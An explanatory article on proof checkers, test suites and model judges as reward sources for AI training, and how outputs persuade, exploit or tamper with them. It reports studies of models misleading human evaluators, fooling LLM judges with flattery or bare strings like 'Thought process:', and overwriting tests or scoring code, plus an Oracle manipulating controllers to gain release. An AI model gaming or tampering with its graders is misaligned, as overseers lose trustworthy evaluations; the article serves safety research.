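# Proof checkers and automated tests as judges that cannot be persuaded

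## Judged outputs, proof checkers and automated tests

Developers score much of what AI systems produce, to compare the systems and to train them. The judge may be a person, another AI model, or a mechanical verifier, which is a program that accepts or rejects an output by a fixed procedure. The two best-known kinds of mechanical verifier are proof checkers, which mathematicians use, and automated tests, which programmers use. Developers now use both to provide rewards when training language models that reason. Unlike human judges, these verifiers have no beliefs and so cannot be persuaded, a property some AI safety researchers hope to use.

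A system scored by a judge can raise its score by persuading the judge as well as by doing better work. A teacher may raise an essay's mark for a sharper argument, but also for a confident tone or a false claim she has no time to check, and the mark is the same in each case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning raw language models into assistants, has this problem because people's ratings of a model's answers determine its reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as rewarding outputs for their downstream effects on evaluators' preferences. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language companion piece by LawZero, the research organisation behind that work, traces sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to training models to please.

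So even a system that only submits text seems to aim at an effect in the world, though "aim" can be meant in a very weak sense here. LawZero uses "care" in a similarly weak sense, in which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence what it outputs.

The problem predates today's language models. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered a perfectly contained Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. A sufficiently skilled Oracle could still use its answers to trick or convince its controllers into giving it more power. In their model, the Oracle picks one output from a list. At least one output would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest reward, so a reward-maximising Oracle picks such an output whatever the question was.

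### Output-directed and world-directed objectives

An output-directed objective, such as "produce a list with these numbers in ascending order", concerns only which output a system produces, regardless of what that output then causes. A world-directed objective, such as "get the reviewer to approve this list", concerns a state of the world that the output is a means to bring about. The two objectives can favour the same list most of the time, but they favour different outputs when another list, or a bad list with a persuasive note attached, would win approval more reliably than the correctly sorted one.

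The difference matters to people who would like powerful AI without giving it goals of its own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew an early version of it in a passage quoted in the post *Tools versus agents*. A tool AI calculates which action would best achieve some end and shows the user the calculation, while an agent AI also carries out the action. But a tool that selects its summaries for their effect on the user is already partway to being an agent, so its objective matters as well as its inability to act. Goals about the world are dangerous because self-preservation and power are useful for almost any of them, according to theoretical work that Bengio and colleagues cite. An objective that concerns only the output gives an AI much less reason to seek either, since influence over a reviewer does not, for example, make a list any more sorted.

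Their own remedy is a predictor with no stake in the effects of its predictions. They would train it by a "consequence-invariant" process, whose updates depend on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions and never on what happens after someone uses a prediction. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then loses the game on purpose to make the prediction come true.

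Armstrong and O'Rourke kept the reward but had an automated system judge the answers. In their "counterfactual Oracle", a random event *E* (an "erasure") occasionally hides the answer from people. The automated system then waits for the facts, compares them with the hidden answer and gives a reward *R*. Otherwise, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read its answer. The reward is thus *I*·*R*, where *I* is 1 if the erasure happened and 0 otherwise. The Oracle gains nothing by charming readers, because only answers that nobody reads can get a reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same design as a causal diagram. It has no arrow from the answer to the reward when people read the answer, and none from the answer to the world when the machine scores it.

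Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company on course for 6 and publicly predicted to make 6 ended up with 7.8. The network learned only from hidden predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it kept predicting what profits would be if no prediction were published. This problem does not arise in mathematics, because reading a proof does not change whether it is valid. The design's inventors also state that it depends on the Oracle being unable to write anything that manipulates the automated judge.

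### A proof checker and a theorem of one line

A proof checker is a mechanical verifier that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from the rules of a logic. Mathematicians usually meet one inside a proof assistant, software for writing such proofs, and the most popular among them is Lean, according to the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, a variant of one that Baanen, Bentkamp and Blanchette use in their course text:

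```
theorem swap (a b : Prop) : a ∧ b → b ∧ a :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line, up to the sign `:=`, is the formal statement, which is the theorem written in the verifier's language. It means "for any propositions *a* and *b*, if *a* and *b* both hold, then *b* and *a* both hold". The second line is the proof. It takes an assumed proof of "*a* and *b*" and names it `h`. From `h` it extracts the right half, a proof of *b*, and the left half, a proof of *a*. The rule `And.intro` joins these two proofs, in that order, into a proof of "*b* and *a*".

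Checking this requires no insight. Lean treats a proposition as a type, a kind of label, and a proof as an object that carries the label. The Lean tutorial calls this "propositions as types". The checker works out the label of the second line and compares it with the one required by the statement. They match, and two blue check marks appear beside the theorem in the editor. If the author had written `h.left h.right` instead, the label would have been "*a* and *b*", and Lean would have reported an error. Adding a comment that the step is standard would not have changed the result.

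Real proofs are far too long to write at this level, so users call tactics, small programs that search for the steps and fill them in. Tactics may contain bugs. The designers of Lean therefore send whatever a tactic produces to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that does the final checking and that users have to trust. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a bad one past a correct kernel. (Kernels have had bugs too.)

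This division of labour matters more as AI writes more of the proofs. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At 13 million lines, that proof is too long for anyone to referee by reading it.

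### Three tests for a sorting function

Programmers seldom prove that their code is right. They run it on examples. A test suite is a finite set of inputs with expected results, on which a program is run, and a unit test is one such check on a small piece of code. For a function that should put a list of numbers in ascending order, a suite might hold three:

| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
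| 5, 4 | 4, 5 |
| the empty list | the empty list |

The test program calls the function on each input and compares the result with the expected one. It accepts the function if all three results match, without inspecting how the function works.

Suppose a programmer writes a function that sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers. Given 2, 2, 1, it returns 1, 2. It still passes the tests, because no input in the table contains a repeat. The suite would also accept a function that does no sorting and just stores the three expected results.

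### Soundness, completeness and accepted errors

Both functions are accepted errors, also commonly called false positives, which are outputs that the verifier passes although they fail the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) expresses this with two variables. *R* is 1 if the verifier accepts an output and 0 if it does not, and *c* is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. An accepted error is an output with *R* = 1 and *c* = 0.

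A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong output, so *R* is never greater than *c*. It is complete if it never rejects a correct output, so *c* is never greater than *R*. (Logicians also call a logic complete when every valid statement in it has a proof, which is a different property.) A verifier can have either property without the other. For example, one that rejects everything is sound but useless, because it rejects the correct outputs too.

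The sorting suite is plainly unsound. It is complete only if its author and the programmer agree on the output format, since a correct function may fail because it returns its numbers as text, such as "1, 2, 3". Such failures are common where a program compares a final answer with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used checkers for mathematical answers. The auditors rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, as one might write 0.5 for 1/2, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

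For the Lean theorem, whether the checker is sound and complete depends on what "correct" means. If it means "proves the formal statement", a checker with a correct kernel is sound. Given enough time and memory, it is also complete for proofs written out in full in Lean's language, though it will reject a flawless proof in English. But suppose the person stating the theorem had mistakenly typed `a ∧ b → a ∧ b`. The checker would rightly accept the proof `fun h => h`, which returns the assumption unchanged, although it shows nothing about swapping. If "correct" means "proves what the person intended", this is an accepted error, and no repair to the kernel would prevent it. Lean's reference manual likewise explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

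### One round of training on verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) means training a model by rewarding the outputs that a mechanical verifier accepts. The term dates from Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular; by Gupta and Joshi's account it now underpins most open reasoning models. One round, with the sorting task as the example, goes like this:

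1. The training program gives the model a prompt: write a function that sorts a list of numbers.
2. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, say four. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. The verifier runs each answer against the three tests and assigns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose that the first answer is a correct sort, the second drops repeated numbers, the third sorts in descending order and the fourth crashes. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0.
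4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less so.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, scores each answer by taking its reward minus the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The size of the push on an answer depends on this score. Here the mean and standard deviation are both 1/2, so the four answers score +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four had passed, every score would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the round. Training repeats this for many rounds, on many prompts. Some versions also add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour.

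Training reinforced the correct sort and the one that loses numbers equally. This applies beyond the example because, as Moya and colleagues point out, RLVR maximises the probability that an output is accepted, and that probability does not depend on what share of the accepted outputs are correct.

### Two questions

A mechanical verifier may remove the judge's openness to influence, or only change the form of that influence. RLHF usually scores answers with a learned model of human preferences, which has flaws that training can exploit. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that replacing this model with a fixed program leaves no flawed reward model to exploit, except that incorrect solutions can still pass, as when code gets through weak tests. That exception may cover most of the problem. In a 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with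 random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai argued that reward hacking cannot happen if the only thing that sees an answer in training is a secure program measuring its distance from the truth. He later added a note that he had changed his mind. In a discussion of the same proposal, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter objected that a secure scorer only moves the difficulty, since a capable enough system might do best by altering the scoring machine. Lean's manual already addresses a milder risk. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code intended to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and recommends stricter checks than the blue marks for anything that might be of that kind.

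The other question is how much valuable work a program can judge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in 2014, as the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* recounts, that some of an Oracle's answers would be easy to check even if they were hard to find. Proofs and sorted lists are examples. But Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that their automated judge could score a forecast about a medical treatment only if somebody tested the treatment. And where developers have extended RLVR to medicine, science and open-ended writing, Gupta and Joshi report, the checking relies on written rubrics and on language models as judges, which brings back a judge that an answer might persuade.

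## How an output persuades a judge, and what a mindless judge lacks

Researchers usually define persuasion broadly. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as influencing the beliefs, attitudes or behaviour of others through communication. By that definition, a valid proof persuades a mathematician, which is harmless. For judged outputs, it is more useful to define persuasion narrowly, as changing a judge's verdict through the judge's beliefs, feelings or attention instead of through the quality being judged. For example, an essay persuades a teacher in this sense if its confident tone raises the mark, but not if a sharper argument does.

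An output can also be wrongly accepted without persuading anyone. An exploit is accepted because of a flaw in the verifier, the formal statement or the tests. The sorting function that loses repeated numbers exploits a test suite with no repeats in it, even if nobody intended it to. Tampering means altering the verifier, its files or its surroundings so that it reports acceptance, for example by overwriting the list of expected results. It is persuasion if the programmer instead attaches a note that a senior engineer has already approved the function, and the reviewer therefore accepts the function without checking it.

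The definition suggests an experiment. Take an output, add words that leave its quality unchanged, and see whether the verdict moves.

### Readers who approved more wrong answers

In the best-known study of the effect in people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and paid people to judge samples from before and after training, without telling them which was which. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

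The reading models trained on rewards from a learned imitation of human judgement, built either for this task or from general chatbot ratings. The programming model got its reward for passing two simple tests. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
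|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its errors. After training, its arguments were consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Carelessness does not explain the result, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

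However, the figures should carry little weight on their own. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the version on ICLR Blogposts, they say they do not question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. Both sides therefore agree that the incentive exists, but it remains unclear how strongly ordinary training brings it out.

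### Appeals that move a model judge

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do. Whether they have beliefs or feelings is disputed, but researchers can at least run the experiment on them cleanly. Hwang and colleagues took questions from six mathematics benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and asked 14 language models to score each solution from 0 to 5. They then added a persuasive sentence and asked again. For four of the judges they report results in detail, which gives 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each technique:

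| Technique | What the writer adds | Score rose (of 24) | Average rise where it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | An appeal to reward the effort made | 23 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | A claim that the judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | A reminder that a judge built for logic will naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | A claim that a mathematics expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
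| Flattery | A compliment to the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | A claim that about 93% of people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | A plea of difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

These effects are small, and some appeals backfired. GPT-4o lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%, when the solution claimed majority support. The four judges were also generous before any persuasion, giving wrong solutions average scores between 2.58 and 4.40, though some of that may be fair partial credit. None of the 14 was immune, and larger models were not consistently harder to persuade. Combining techniques had a larger effect. Consistency and identity together raised one judge's scores by 10.6% on a set of simple word problems. Telling that judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not against identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended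 to make matters worse, because the persuasive language ended up in its reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that model judges can stand in for human ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write wrong solutions to grade-school problems that a smaller model would accept. As the small model found the wrong solutions harder to catch, so did people working under a time limit. The researchers had not expected this to transfer so well.

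Other outputs that persuade a model judge would not persuade a person. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one by accident when a training run collapsed. The judge was a language model that was given the reference answer and only had to check whether a response matched it. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was submitting openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of its outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

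Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty responses on a range of judges. Two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accepted "Thought process:" 60% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o accepted bare punctuation, such as a colon, in up to 35% of cases. Claude 4 did far better, with a worst rate of 4.1% on a set of general-knowledge questions. These attacks are better described as exploits than as persuasion, though they work on a judge that flattery can also sway. A colon does not flatter anyone or claim authority, and a human marker would fail it at once.

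### The argument in four steps

If judges with minds, and models that imitate them, respond to appeals of this kind, a judge without a mind looks attractive. The argument goes as follows:

1. Persuasion works through a judge's beliefs, feelings or attention.
2. A mechanical verifier has none of these. It computes a fixed function of the output.
3. So no output can persuade it.
4. So scoring by a mechanical verifier gives a system no reason to influence a mind.

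This is more modest than a claim in some of the technical literature. A survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. But exploits also count as tricks, and the four steps don't rule them out.

Step 1 is a definition, so it cannot be false, but it could make the argument empty. A padlock cannot be persuaded either, yet burglars still get past padlocks. The value of the conclusion depends on steps 2 and 4.

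Step 2 runs two ideas together, and the fixed function turns out to be the less important one. A language model whose weights no longer change, run without randomness, also computes a fixed function. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the verdict of a yes-or-no model judge as a single number,

*F* = *z*(No) − *z*(Yes),

where each *z* is the score the model gives to that word as the next one. The judge accepts when *F* is below zero. Nothing about this is less fixed than a proof checker's kernel, yet every word of the submitted text goes into the calculation of *F*, so a compliment can shift it.

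A mechanical verifier is hard to persuade because very little of the output can affect its verdict. Lean discards comments before the kernel checks the proof, and a test suite checks only what the program returns on the chosen inputs. Adding a flattering remark in a comment therefore, by design, cannot change the verdict. Hwang and colleagues had to measure how much such remarks changed their judges' verdicts, whereas anyone who reads a proof checker's rules can see that they have no effect.

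Step 3 follows, but only for the verifier. It does not cover the person who reads the formal statement and decides that it matches the intended meaning, or anyone who later uses the accepted output.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. It also assumes that the score comes only from the verifier and that nobody adjusts the verifier in response to what the system writes. The first assumption fails for a model that also goes through RLHF, because such a model keeps whatever reason RLHF gave it to please people. Even if both assumptions hold, a system with no reason to influence people may still influence them.

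The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues illustrates the difference, though its numbers warrant caution. No person or model of a person read the programs during training. An automated check rewarded each program for passing the two simplest of its problem's tests (34 on average). The researchers chose this reward to mimic their evaluators, who had written 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Even so, people approved the model's wrong programs more often after training, partly because the programs were harder to read, which led evaluators to read less and test more. When the researchers instead used the correct reward, which for programs meant passing every test, the resulting models misled people far less often.

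Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar with a sounder reward. They trained a model only for correct final answers, which a computer algebra program checked, and its solutions became accurate but hard for people to evaluate in the time they had. The reward favoured neither confusing the reader nor being clear. These results do not refute the argument, which is about incentives, but they do show that its conclusion does not rule out such a system misleading people.

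### Whether an exploit is persuasion under another name

A sceptic may say that exploiting a test and persuading a person differ only in name. The sorting function that loses numbers gets a reward of 1 from the tests, a flattering but wrong answer gets a reward of 1 from a gullible reader, and training reinforces both. On this view, an exploit is persuasion of a very simple judge, and replacing people with programs only changes how the judge can be fooled.

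The usual reply is that a flaw in a program is determined in advance, can be reproduced and repaired, and can be found without a model of people. Some of these points are stronger than others.

Being fixed and reproducible separates programs from people, but hardly from model judges. Wen and colleagues had to make sure that no evaluator saw a question twice, since someone might judge it better the second time. A test suite returns the same result for the lossy sorting function on the hundredth run as on the first. But Hwang and colleagues also ran their open models only once per solution, because at the chosen settings the same text always got the same score.

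Test suites and model judges differ more clearly in how they are repaired, though the difference is less sharp than the reply suggests. Anyone who notices the missing numbers can add the input 2, 2, 1 to the sorting suite, after which that function fails and a reader can see why. The owner of a model judge has to retrain it and measure the result. Retraining sometimes works well. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences such as "To solve the problem, we need to...", labelled them as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten near-empty responses.

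Li and colleagues tested a retrained judge by using it in training. With the original judge, 5 of 10 training runs on one mathematics benchmark and 3 of 10 on another collapsed into outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, mostly empty ones on the first benchmark. No runs collapsed with the retrained judge. But Gupta and Joshi note that a new search for strings that fool the retrained judges found some that still worked 8.75% to 31% of the time.

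Repairs to programs are not complete either. Gupta and Joshi describe one project that hardened the scripts grading tool-using agents and cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, and another that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. The two kinds of judge can therefore have similar failure rates, but developers can fix a specific flaw in a program for good and inspect the repair, while retraining a model judge lowers its error rate for reasons nobody can fully determine.

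The most important point for safety is that a system can get good at finding inputs a test suite doesn't cover without learning what makes a reviewer trust it. That second skill would worry people if it appeared elsewhere. Training against a model judge offers less assurance. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write wrong solutions that fooled a small model, the solutions also fooled people.

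Even this part of the reply weakens when people write the tests. Wen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator had written, although the model had never seen those tests in training. To pass unseen tests, a wrong program must handle the cases people tend to think of and fail only on the ones they forget, which amounts to a crude kind of knowledge about people. A proof checker leaves much less room for such knowledge because its kernel applies the rules of a logic rather than examples somebody thought of.

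The sceptic is right that the immediate damage is the same, because the same wrong output earns the same reward in the two cases. The reply is also right that the cases differ in what a system learns by succeeding and in what the judge's owner can do about it afterwards.

### A comment, a hybrid and an owner who listens

Suppose a model writes the comment `# An elegant solution, as an expert like you will see` above its sorting function. If tests alone decide the score, the comment earns nothing, because Python ignores it when the program runs. By chance, it may appear in passing answers in one round of training and in failing ones in another, so the updates will make such comments more likely at some times and less likely at others, with no consistent trend. For the same reason, training will not remove them. A model that flattered readers before training can still do so afterward, and a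 person who later reads the code may be won over.

Some comments do affect how code is checked. For example, tools that check Python code for type errors skip a line marked `# type: ignore`. If the verifier includes such a tool, a model could learn to add that comment wherever its code is faulty. This would be an exploit rather than persuasion, because the comment is an instruction to a program and its effect doesn't depend on anyone understanding English.

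A verifier that uses a language model in one of its steps is harder to classify. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a test from Meta in which AI agents carry out errands on a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or rescheduling a meeting. The verifier compares each action that changes something on the phone with a list of correct actions that people prepared. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replies to. Where wording may vary, as in the text of a message, a language model decides whether the agent's version is equivalent. Other rules check the order and timing of actions.

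On 450 runs that people had labelled, this hybrid agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successful. A language model judging whole runs by itself scored 72% and 53% on the same measures. This suggests that most of the hybrid's accuracy comes from its mechanical parts.

During training, however, an agent rewarded by an early version of the verifier learned to fool it on search tasks. In these tasks, the agent can read anything before sending the user one message with the answer, and the verdict depends almost entirely on how a language model judges that message. The agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complicated strings of code, which overwhelmed the judge and were accepted. In one case, the user asked which contact they had the most events with. The agent replied with unfinished template commands that named nobody, and the verifier accepted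 the reply. The researchers stopped the problem in later experiments by adding a style check, which also relies on a language model.

Strictly speaking, the Gaia2 verifier is not mechanical, because a language model gives part of the verdict. Step 2 of the argument holds for the exact matches but fails for the message text, and an agent under training needs only one weak step. The agent found something closer to an exploit than to persuasion, though a human reader might also give up on pages of dense code and approve them. The 99% figure was a poor guide to this risk because it came from runs by assorted agents on the benchmark's tasks, not from an agent rewarded for getting past this judge.

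In the last case, the verifier contains no language model, but its owner can change the tests in response to complaints. Owners often should listen, since rule-based checkers can reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. But once complaints can change the tests, the verdicts come to depend on what the owner believes. If the owner also reads the system's outputs, a remark such as "the third test is wrong, any competent engineer would accept this" could persuade the owner to change the test. Ease of repair counted in favour of programs, but it also makes this kind of persuasion possible.

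How much this matters depends on the system's objective. In the round of training described earlier, the verifier sets the reward before anyone reads the answer, so a complaint inside the answer cannot raise the reward for that answer. A system with an output-directed objective therefore gains nothing from complaining, but one with a world-directed objective, such as high scores in future rounds, could gain a good deal if the complaint leads the owner to loosen the tests.

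Freezing the verifier would close this route but also keep every existing mistake. Having a language model make the repairs is also risky. In one set of coding environments that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the repair tests that models wrote were defective and rejected the known correct solution. A more promising rule is to act only on complaints that include a runnable example. If someone reports that the sorting suite accepts a function that loses numbers, the owner can run the function on 2, 2, 1 and compare the result with the specification, without deciding how much to trust the person or program that complained.

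## Satisfying a function or making a machine say yes

A system could get wrong outputs accepted by persuading the owner to loosen the tests, or by loosening them itself if it had access to the right files. Whether it has any reason to do either depends on whether it aims to satisfy the function being tested or to get the verifier to accept its outputs. A mechanical verifier's reward is consistent with both aims.

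Let *V* be the function the verifier is supposed to compute, with *V*(*x*) = 1 if the output *x* should be accepted and 0 if it should be rejected. For the sorting suite, *V*(*x*) = 1 exactly when the program *x* passes all three tests. One possible aim is to satisfy *V*, which means finding an *x* with *V*(*x*) = 1. Whether *x* satisfies *V* is a mathematical fact that no event can change. If someone overwrites the expected results, the computer computes a different function, but a program that failed *V* still fails *V*. The other possible aim is to get a pass, which means making a physical computer report "pass". Writing a correct program achieves this, and so does overwriting the expected results.

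Satisfying *V* is an output-directed objective, while getting a pass is a world-directed one. Neither is the same as wanting a good sorting function. The program that drops repeated numbers satisfies *V*, so both aims allow exploits of weak tests. Only the aim of getting a pass allows tampering. Whether exploiting a bug in the verifier's own code satisfies *V* depends on how one defines *V*. A false proof that a faulty kernel accepts satisfies *V* if *V* means "accepted by this code as written", but not if it means "valid by the rules of the logic".

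### A training record that fits both aims

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 programming tasks and never alters a test, and the computer reports "pass" exactly when *V*(*x*) = 1. A model that aims to satisfy *V* and one that aims to get a pass would submit the same programs and earn the same rewards, so the developers can't tell from these tasks which one they have. The next task is to write a sorting function, and someone has left the file of expected results open to editing. The model that aims to satisfy *V* still writes the function, while the other may edit the file if that is easier.

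In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs. They recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and its performance looked perfect until someone moved the coin.

A model may also have neither aim. *Physics of RL*, a post on how training shapes a model's reasoning, points out that in the extreme case a model could memorise a good action for every training task without representing reward.

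### Fetzer's objection to program verification

Computer scientists argued over a related distinction long before anyone trained language models on verdicts. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that the field equivocated between algorithms and programs. In his view, people can prove things about algorithms because they are logical structures, but programs are causal models of those structures, and logic alone can't establish what a physical machine will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

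People who verified programs for a living objected to Fetzer's article. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, complained that he had misrepresented the field's goals, which had never included an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025) gives a fuller reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He notes that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models and then check the predictions against the world, and nobody calls physics a category error. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

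seL4 is an operating system kernel with a full proof of functional correctness. Its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the timing, and whether the interface is the one they intended.

Paulson's reply is convincing for ordinary engineering. But a verifier is also a program on a physical machine, and training may trigger faults in it that would rarely occur by chance. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. On an ordinary road this may never happen. Training, however, tries a huge number of outputs and reinforces those that earn a reward, so it can find and reinforce an output that triggers a similarly rare fault. An assumption such as "the expected results stay as they were", which is reasonable when only chance could break it, therefore needs to be enforced when breaking it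 earns a reward.

### Reward tampering and designs against it

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering, meaning that tampering would help it get reward. They distinguish two types. Reward function tampering changes the rule that computes the reward, for example by overwriting the expected results. Reward-function-input tampering corrupts the information that the rule receives, for example by making an easier problem look like the one the user set.

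To prevent tampering with the function, they propose an agent that rates possible futures by its current reward function. Such an agent would see no value in overwriting the expected results, because its current function gives no credit for the unsorted lists that would follow. Depending on how it plans, it may also resist its developers' corrections to the function. To prevent tampering with the input, they propose basing reward on the agent's best estimate of the actual situation instead of on raw data that it could falsify. Together, the two designs can remove the instrumental goal for either kind of tampering.

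These designs bring an agent close to the aim of satisfying *V*. But they apply to agents whose designers specify how to evaluate plans. In RLVR, nobody specifies how the resulting model evaluates a plan to edit a file, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Models that could overwrite their evaluator

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small task that a model can either solve or tamper with. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can change both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes after the model's changes. A second score, not used in training, checks the expression against the original problem. The model has cheated if the reward is 1 and the second score is 0.

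Gupta and Joshi trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then trained those six to imitate 15,599 sample solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to prepare models for reinforcement learning. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it found no answer, and because the researchers kept every sample that passed the test, about 1.2% of them contained cheating. When the six went through reinforcement learning again, two of them, both from the Qwen family, cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, and their true scores collapsed.

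The other four cheated little or not at all, but at least one of them was capable of cheating often. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after the original preparation, but reached about 80% when the researchers used 2,000 samples, whether 5%, 10% or 20% of them contained cheating.

The models also cheated in different ways. A small Qwen model trained only with reinforcement learning changed the target to a number it could reach, and never altered the check. A larger one, trained on the samples first, nearly always disabled the check. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the small model tampered with the input and the larger one with the function.

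In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) also let models overwrite their evaluator on programming problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a rebound pattern in which the model tries to tamper and fails, retreats, and later succeeds, most readily when honest work earns little. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems on the first try.

Wu and Tang found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked the tampering. When they reduced the training credit for answers that showed it strongly, the tampering rate fell to 24.9% and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only while the model wrote its answers, without changing the credit, left the tampering rate at 72.3%.

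Both experiments made tampering unusually easy, but it also happens elsewhere. The US standards agency NIST reports that evaluators at the research organisation METR saw models modify tests or scoring code, often successfully.

So some models do more than satisfy *V*, but that does not show they have formed a general aim of getting a pass. Changing a particular file may just be a habit that was rewarded in training, like running right in the coin game. Khalifa and colleagues report that the larger Qwen model cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose its most probable next word, but in 85.0% when it chose partly at random. They take this as a sign that the model had collapsed onto a single stereotyped response. But they also found that cheating carried over to coding benchmarks the models had not trained on, which is harder to explain as a habit tied to one file.

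### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to separate a habit from an aim is to keep the task the same and change what the model believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with two copies of the same model. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If *R* is how often a copy then writes in style *f*, the measure is

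*R*(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*).

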